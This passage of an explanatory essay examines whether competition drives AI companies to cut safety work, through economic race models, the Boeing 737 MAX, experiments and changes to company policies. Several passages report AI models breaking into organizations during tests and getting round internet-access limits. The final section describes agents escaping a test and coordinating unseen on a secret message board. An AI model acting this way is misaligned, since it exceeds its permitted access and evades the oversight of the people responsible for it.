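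For example, a firm could spend another month removing a bug before release, or release now and write a patch for £2 million. Each customer would gain £1 from having the program a month earlier and lose 40p to the bug before the patch arrived. If the firm can charge for the 60p difference, releasing early brings in £60,000 with 100,000 customers and £6 million with 10 million. Only the larger sum covers the cost of the patch, so the firm should release the program with the bug only if it has the larger market. A larger market can therefore lead to a worse product on the day of release.

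A buggy release can still be good for customers. Arora and colleagues found that a monopolist releases a program later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. In the working-paper version, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a second firm. With this competition, the firm whose product customers value more releases earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but spends more on patches. Competition lowers quality at launch in this case, but customers may still be better off because they get the program sooner and the firm supports it better.

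The case for releasing early and patching later depends on the bug doing little harm before the patch arrives, and on customers installing the patch. In March 2017 Microsoft issued a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals, because their owners had not installed the patch.

The expected cost of rushing a release depends on whether a serious fault can be repaired. If 1 − *Q* in the formula for quality is the chance that a product worth £100 million has such a fault, releasing it after 3.6 months instead of 8.8 raises that chance from 23 to 55 per cent. If a repair costs £10 million, the rush adds about £3 million to the expected cost, and customers may well gain more than that from having the product five months sooner. If the fault instead causes £1 billion of irreversible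 damage, the rush adds more than £300 million, over three times the product's value. The firm will still choose 3.6 months if other people bear that damage.

Whether a company can undo a flawed AI release depends partly on where the model runs. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it for every user at once, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 three days after launch. A company can't recall an open-weight model, because anyone may have kept a copy. Even when a company hosts the model itself, it can fix a failed safeguard but can't retrieve data already stolen with the model's help.

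### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Many people blame the crashes on Boeing's race with Airbus, but official inquiries differed in how closely they examined the rivalry.

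Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with more efficient engines, in December 2010. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 aircraft from Airbus, and the next month Boeing committed to putting new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the 737 handled, and Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to compensate.

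The final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee, written by staff of its Democratic majority and published in September 2020, emphasized the rivalry most. It found that pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs, protect the schedule and avoid slowing production. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required the training. Presenting MCAS as an important new function would have made that requirement more likely. But competitive pressure was only one of the report's five main themes. The others were faulty technical assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing's influence over the FAA.

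In October 2019, Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air 737 MAX crash, including reliance on one sensor, wrong assumptions about how pilots would react, missing information in the manuals, a badly calibrated replacement sensor, and failures by maintenance staff and crew. They did not list competition with Airbus. That month, an international panel of aviation regulators reviewing the FAA's approval of the aircraft found signs of undue pressure on Boeing engineers who did certification work, but it did not trace that pressure to Airbus. These omissions are weak evidence that the rivalry didn't matter, because accident and certification inquiries seldom examine why a company chose its commercial strategy.

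The 737 MAX is a less clear example of rushing than people often suppose. Nearly six years passed between Boeing's decision to build it and the first delivery in May 2017, and a few more months might not have led anyone to question MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. Competition with Airbus more clearly affected what Boeing built. It made an updated 737 more attractive than a new design, and it gave Boeing a strong reason to keep the differences from earlier 737s small, or at least to make them look small. None of these inquiries showed that Boeing would have designed MCAS more safely without a rival.

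Boeing could fix the software, and the corrected version compares readings from two sensors. Boeing began work on the fix after the first crash, while airlines kept flying the aircraft. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet. The second crash came three months later, before the new software was ready, and killed 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, and American airlines could not fly passengers on it again until late 2020.

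## How does a race affect safety when one firm's accident would hurt them all?

When regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX, Airbus's aircraft kept flying. But an accident with a very powerful AI system might hurt the developer's rivals too, because a system that escaped its developer's control could harm everyone. This shared risk gives every company a reason to be careful, but a company that slows down removes only the danger from its own system, and a rival may build an equally dangerous one a few months later.

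Suppose two companies are racing to build a system that could cause a disaster for both. The first to finish gains 100 and the other gains 20. Whichever company wins, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which each loses 1,000. This risk lowers the expected value of both outcomes by 100, so finishing first is worth 0 and finishing second is worth −80. The gap is 80, the same as if the system were harmless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, and concludes that a shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision to race.

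A shared danger has no effect on a company's decision to hurry only if the danger is the same however fast the companies work. If a company could win only by doubling the chance of disaster to 20 per cent, hurrying would raise its expected loss by 100 for a gain of 80, and it would do better to let its rival win. A shared danger therefore restrains a company only to the extent that its own haste adds to the danger.

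### How much safety would a team give up to win?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

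Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger *μ* makes the result depend more on ability and less on taking risks.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the cut brings a gain of *εse*/*μ*. It also makes the team's AI more dangerous, which matters only if the team wins, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

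*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team wins less often, so it suffers less often from its own recklessness. A small cut in safety, however, improves its chances of winning as much as before.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take fewer precautions. If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap *Δ* between the two strongest teams. The leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With any more safety than that, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions enough to overtake. With *μ* = 2, the risk of disaster is as follows:

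| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own capability. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team that knows nothing thinks it has an even chance of winning, so it takes the danger of its own AI seriously. A team that learns its capability is only 0.5 knows it has a one in four chance of winning, so it has less reason to worry about what its AI would do and cuts its safety to 0.25. A team with the maximum capability of 2 stays completely safe, but it can't become any safer to make up for the others.

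Public information adds another danger because two strong teams may learn that they are nearly equal. If their capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.1. If each had known only its own capability, they would have chosen safety levels of 0.95 and 0.9.

These results have exceptions. Making everything public can lower the risk. With two teams, *μ* = 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 0.82 when each team knows only its own capability and 0.73 when everything is public. Extra teams can also make a race safer. With *μ* = 10, an enmity of 1 and private information, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the best of five is rarely weak.

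Enmity makes a larger difference in the table than information does. An enmity of 1 seems extreme for companies, since it means a company's managers would consider a competitor's safe success as bad as a disaster. They might come close to that if they thought the competitor would misuse a powerful AI. A good prize for coming second has an effect like that of lower enmity, because it makes losing less bad.

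### Luck, losers and second thoughts

In this model, the team with even the slightest advantage always wins, so two teams that know they are exactly level abandon safety altogether. They would be more careful if luck also affected who won. Suppose two level teams have an enmity of 1, and that cutting safety by 0.1 raises a team's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. Each team then chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the same cut raised its chance only to 55 per cent, both would choose complete safety.

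Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied this effect more generally. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to win the race, and that public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead is very likely to win it. The top place among AI models has changed hands so often that a small lead clearly hasn't settled the AI race so far.

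Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, a company that comes second still releases its model, which may also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the loser's precautions matter too. If everyone's safety depends partly on the losers, the danger is probably greater than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because losers tend to be weaker teams that take fewer precautions, and each team can leave some of the work of preventing a disaster to the others.

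Each team in the model also makes a single choice and can't change it, whereas real developers can wait and see what their rivals do. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model rival states that choose when to deploy a technology and may do so before learning how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Rivals who can watch each other over time may also hold back for as long as the others do.

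The least realistic assumption may be that safety always slows a team down. Some of the training that makes an AI model useful, such as teaching it to follow instructions, can also make it less likely to do harm. Suppose the first 0.3 of safety didn't slow a team down. In the race between five teams that know nothing, with *μ* = 2 and an enmity of 1, the teams choose 0.4 anyway, so nothing would change. If the first 0.5 didn't slow them down, they would choose 0.5. Safety work that also improves the product therefore sets a minimum level of safety, and it reduces the danger only if that minimum is higher than the level the teams would otherwise choose.

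### Racing towards an expected loss

A company can also neglect safety without deliberately skipping any tests, by assigning its researchers and computers to other work. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

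A much simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose firms have equal budgets, and each firm's chance of winning is proportional to its spending on speed. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster equals the share of the winner's budget spent on speed. If there is no disaster, the winner gains 100. If there is one, every firm loses 100, including any that dropped out.

| Firms | Share of budget spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Average payoff per firm | Payoff for a firm that drops out |
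|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 | −20 |
| 4 | 27% | 27% | −9 | −25 |
| 5 | 29% | 29% | −14 | −27 |

With four firms, each would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one dropped out, the other three would carry on, and the firm that left would face nearly the same danger with no chance of the prize. Each firm expects to lose 25 by leaving and 9 by staying, so it stays. Dziuda gave the same explanation in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), saying that a catastrophe would affect the firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well race and hope to win.

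Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical number, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the simple example, the critical number is three. It would be seven if each firm lost 20 in a disaster instead of 100, and fewer than three if each lost 1,000. Nobody can measure these quantities for AI, so the model can't show whether the present number of frontier AI companies is above or below the critical number.

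This may help explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology that might cause it. They could believe their warnings and still think that leaving the race would achieve little. They may also want common rules to free them from pressure to keep up, as Bueno de Mesquita pointed out in the Harris School of Public Policy article. But executives who exaggerate the danger to impress investors might behave the same way, so this behaviour is only weak evidence for the model.

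A firm in the model can gain by binding itself to go slower. If one firm in the two-firm race commits to spending only 10 per cent of its budget on speed, its rival's best response is to cut its own share from 20 to about 15 per cent. The chance of disaster falls from 20 to 13 per cent, and the payoffs rise from 20 each to 22 for the committed firm and 38 for its rival. The commitment has to be binding because, once the rival has slowed down, the first firm would do better to raise its share to about 18 per cent.

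In the full model, larger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer if the number of firms is below the critical number and more dangerous if it is above. Restricting every firm's computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms, though it would also give everyone more time to prepare.

Economists disagree about whether additional competitors add to the danger. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which the danger comes from having at least two players, and any further players make everyone less reckless. This may be because extra speed seldom changes who wins when there are many players, as in a crowded patent race. In Polborn's model, whether a given level of activity can last depends only on the most reckless player, so replacing one player could matter more than removing several.

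### When carelessness spreads by imitation

The firms in these models work out their best strategy in advance. Real firms may instead copy whichever competitor seems to be doing well. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) use evolutionary game theory to study this process in *To regulate or not*. In their model, developers in a large population race against each other in pairs and tend to adopt the strategies of those who earn more. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and others start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

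Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but brings a 60 per cent chance of a setback that wipes out its gains. The prize is 100, and rivals who finish together share it. If the race is short, the prize matters far more than any profits along the way. The model counts reward per unit of time, so finishing sooner is worth more. A developer's average reward is then:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
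|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

If half the developers are safe, the safe ones earn 25 on average and the unsafe ones earn 45. Safe developers therefore copy the unsafe ones until everyone is unsafe and earns 30. Each would earn 50 if all of them were safe.

Suppose unsafe development is *g* times as fast as safe development, and *p* is the chance of a setback. Unsafe development spreads when *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*g*), but developers are collectively better off being safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*g*. With *g* = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.78 and 0.33. When *p* is between them, imitating one another leaves developers worse off, and regulation could help. Above 0.78, safe development spreads without regulation. Below 0.33, unsafe development spreads and everyone is better off. At a 20 per cent risk, for example, two unsafe developers each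 earn 60, while two safe ones each earn 50.

In a long race, profits along the way matter more than the prize, and developers may be too cautious. Suppose two safe developers earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe developers earn 1.5 each before any setback, even though customers discover their carelessness half the time and refuse to buy. For some costs and speeds, safe development spreads however small the risk of a setback, although unsafe development would pay better whenever that risk is below a third. Han and colleagues argue that society should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

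However, "society" here means only the developers, so the model doesn't count harm to the public. Counting that harm could make unsafe development a bad idea at much lower risks. Han and colleagues report that their results hold even when the racers share the setback. That is probably because the loser of a short race has almost nothing to lose. An AI catastrophe that killed people or destroyed other businesses would be quite different.

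The results also depend on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found much less unsafe development in networks where a few developers have many competitors and most have few. Giving every developer the same number of competitors made almost no difference. The frontier AI companies all compete with one another, so the original model probably describes them better.

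### People and language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested this kind of race in an experiment. They recruited 471 people online and included 338 in their main analysis. Participants played in pairs, each running an imaginary company. In every round, a safe choice moved a company forward one step and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps. The unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose the safe option and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose the unsafe one.

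After the fifth round, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two companies split the points if they were level. A player who won or tied could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

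The game gives players a strong reason to be unsafe at least once. If both are always safe in a nine-round race, they tie and get 59 points each. A player who makes one unsafe choice while the other stays safe wins 110 points. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, one unsafe choice carries only a 10 per cent chance of losing those points, so it is worth about 99 points on average.

This may be why raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent had almost no effect (0.03 standard deviations) on how often people chose to be unsafe. The researchers had expected a clear fall. A group they added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, was more reckless than the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. People's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either.

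In the exploratory analyses, players who had just made a safe choice had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to an unsafe one if their rival had just made an unsafe choice. The estimate roughly halved, and fell just short of statistical significance, in another analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless from the start.

The evidence linking falling behind to unsafe choices is weak. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just been unsafe, those further behind were, if anything, slightly less likely to be unsafe again. It is therefore too early to conclude that those who are behind in real races are the main danger.

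Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game, with 60 records of play for each of seven models. These were the shares of unsafe choices in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

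GPT-5.4-nano matched people's average, but its choices followed different patterns. People responded mostly to what their rival had just done, whereas Claude Opus 5 almost always made the unsafe choice at the lowest risk and almost never did at the highest. Among the models that received this test, telling them that they were running a company with a bold rather than a cautious executive raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models follow a prompt than of any settled attitude to risk.

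The models may not have understood the game, either. Pham and colleagues tested the understanding of only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Larger models may do better. The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. Neither became steadily more reckless as players were added, but the payoffs changed too, so this isn't a clean test of whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

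In both experiments, an unsafe player risked only their own earnings. The results can therefore show how competition affects people who gamble with their own money, but not whether people would hold back if one player's accident hurt everyone. To test that, researchers would have to put at risk something valuable that both players owned before the race began. Making players share the setback would not be enough, because a player who is always safe and loses a nine-round race to one who is always unsafe has earned only about 5 points, and so has very little to protect.

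## Has competition led AI companies to cut safety work?

AI companies test their models in private, so outsiders seldom know how much testing a company did, let alone what it left out. Researchers running a laboratory race, by contrast, can count every unsafe choice. Signs that a company had cut its safety work would include shorter or less thorough tests, weaker written commitments, and staff warnings that managers ignored. Showing that competition was the cause would take further evidence, such as a launch date chosen to beat a competitor's or a policy that mentions competitors. Otherwise, the reason may be that the company was careless or changed its mind about what was worth testing.

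### Less time for testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests into about a week. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had nine days and that executives wanted to launch before Google's event. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. This evidence is unusually direct because it links short testing to a particular rival, but it comes largely from unnamed sources.

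Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned that week and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint is stronger evidence that OpenAI neglected safety than that competition was the cause, because a company can put products ahead of safety even without rivals.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run tests that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the testing and linked the change to pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that OpenAI revised its safety rules shortly after these reports. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness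 Framework* (2025) said the company could now improve its models more often and had built automated tests to "keep up with this faster cadence", while experts continued to do slower "deep dives".

Fewer days do not necessarily mean less testing, because a computer can put ten thousand questions to a model overnight, which would take human testers months. But automated tests mostly check for faults that somebody has already thought of, and a tester of GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI announced o3 nearly four months before releasing it, so it could also have examined the model before the final few days. The reports are good evidence that testers had less time, but weaker evidence that OpenAI missed dangers it would otherwise have found.

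A company may lengthen the gap between safety tests in order to test more carefully. Anthropic's first safety policy required a full round of tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late, after using the extra time to improve its methods, and then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) says it wanted to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", where elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do. The company also admits that some of its earlier tests left out basic techniques.

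Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 after its safety staff warned that the model might help people make biological weapons, even though rivals were hurrying out their own models and Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of more than $61 billion. According to a Bloomberg account relayed in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), Amodei told staff to take the time they needed, a decision he called painful. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared. Because the delay was short and the tests were reassuring, nobody learned what Anthropic would have done if the tests had confirmed the danger.

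### Promises that depend on rivals

A company's published safety policy is firmer evidence than an anonymous account because anyone can read it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. Under the framework, if OpenAI rigorously confirmed that another developer had released such a model without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". OpenAI would have to judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce it, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

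Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 90 out of 100, and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that score 40. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would allow OpenAI to drop to 41. A third company with the same rule could do the same, so the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them.

The requirement not to add to the overall risk is stricter, but how much it restrains OpenAI depends on the danger. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from the rival's model, weaker refusals from OpenAI's model may add little risk. But when the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, a rival's carelessness doesn't justify carelessness by OpenAI, because a second unsafe system adds to the risk. If two systems each have an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 10 per cent (1 − 0.95²).

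The clause allows OpenAI to respond to rivals, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has lowered a safeguard. Under the framework, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider rivals more routinely. When they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they take into account the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have already released. The clause's conditions do not apply to this judgement.

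The April 2025 update also reduced required testing by removing persuasion, such as a model's ability to spread disinformation, from the list of dangers OpenAI had to test for. OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, so the change is not evidence that competition was responsible.

Anthropic was more explicit about its rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. As Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain, the company had promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version of 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaced this with promises that depend on what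 competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead, and no rival will soon have a comparable model | To delay until it can make a strong case that its model is safe, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival with a comparable model can make a strong case for safety | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
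| The race is close, and some rivals cannot make a strong case for safety | No promise to delay |

The policy has no entry for the situation in the last row. Its promises to delay also apply only to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. For the promise about being ahead, Anthropic would need "clear evidence" that no competitor was close. It would seldom have such evidence, because the company with the top released model changes about every seven weeks.

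The new policy is close to the strategy of a firm in an assurance game, where a firm runs tests when it is confident that its rivals will too. Anthropic says a "collective action problem" led to the change, because its old policy made promises "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It argues that if a careful company stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

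This is the best-documented effect of competition on safety, because a company weakened a promise and named its rivals as the reason. But Anthropic acted in advance, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The old promise was also less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, points out that earlier versions of the policy reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

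A weaker promise does not necessarily mean less safety work. Anthropic newly committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing the dangers that rivals create anyway, its board and a separate trust must both approve the report. In April 2026 it clarified that it might pause in other situations too, and in the July 2026 version of its policy it writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

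Outsiders also dispute whether companies follow their own rules. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its safety framework requires against a model acting on its own aims, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI replied that the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The framework can be read either way, because the requirement appears under the heading of long-range autonomy but mentions only a model's other dangerous abilities. A company short of time may prefer the less demanding reading, but a company without rivals may prefer it too.

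### What staff have said

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Kim, *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*). He left before his stock options vested, so he had little to gain financially from the criticism. Two days later, two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind also criticized the pace of development, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026).

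Some people who stayed were just as worried. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, Hindustan Times reported. Drake Thomas, who works on safety there, said he would give up his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. These statements are strong evidence that well-informed people think the technology is dangerous and companies are moving too fast, but weaker evidence that managers cut safety work, because they give little detail about particular tests or warnings.

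In November, Axios described similar concerns among current employees of both companies, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could still be fixed, according to Business Today. Some feared that executives could put commercial interests ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back a model even at a commercial cost. People who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, though some colleagues may keep quiet to protect their jobs. A fear that executives could choose profit is also weaker evidence than having seen them do it.

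OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### Pauses, delays and a shelved model

If competition always overrode safety, companies would not stop work while their rivals carried on. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026:

| Announced | Company | What it stopped | Trigger | Length |
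|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for models it planned to release | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Followed break-ins by its own models during tests | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model got round limits on internet access | 11 days |
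| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorized behaviour by the model | Seven weeks until the next Astra |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's August changes caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its largest planned training run and many smaller projects stayed on hold after the two weeks. The new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Amelia Glaese, who runs research and safety at OpenAI, said staff could not proceed until their work met the new requirements.

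Not every rival slowed down when OpenAI paused. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies. But it is hard to find a rival that clearly gained from the pause.

OpenAI's September pause in training lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Customers would have noticed little, since OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, during the pause. A pause in training mainly delays later models, so it may not affect sales for months.

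OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model held back to meet the company's safety standards. The delay lasted seven weeks, about as long as a model typically keeps the lead, and in that time first Google and then Anthropic took the top place on Artificial Analysis's index. The delay may have helped them, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how well GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored.

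Anthropic announced its own summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the announcement, so the pauses did not stop it from launching models either.

Anthropic's November decision to delay training its latest model is stronger evidence against the claim that companies cut safety to compete, because no incident forced it. Amodei said the company was holding itself to a higher standard, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security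 issues in its internal systems. Amodei described American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a significant lead did not apply, and that the company was more cautious than its policy required.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day despite the delay, adding about $260 billion to the company's value if the share count had not changed since the listing. Other news may have moved the price, and some investors may have hoped that the regulation Amodei called for would favour Anthropic. The company had also just raised $81.3 billion, so it could afford to wait. It is too early to tell whether rivals will gain, because the delay lasts until at least January 2027.

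UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up some of the lost time. The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that stopped completely for six weeks of the year would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as the year before (2 × 46/52).

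Most of these pauses followed an accident or dangerous behaviour. They show that companies sometimes accept delays after seeing a problem, but not that they had taken enough care beforehand. A company could cut its precautions to keep up with rivals and still stop work when something went wrong.

Companies also publish more about safety than they used to. OpenAI already reported on what its models could do, and in 2025 it began reporting on its safeguards too. Anthropic added its risk reports in 2026. Competition has not stopped this growth, though part of it is due to legal requirements. OpenAI published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit requirements in California and the European Union. Writing these reports takes staff time but reveals little to rivals, since both companies allow themselves to remove commercially sensitive details. The length of a report is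 a poor measure of safety work, because a company can write many pages about a brief test.

### The Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 could have happened because a company was hurrying. OpenAI's models escaped a test involving more than 1,200 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents shared information on a secret message board, and nobody noticed the attack at first.

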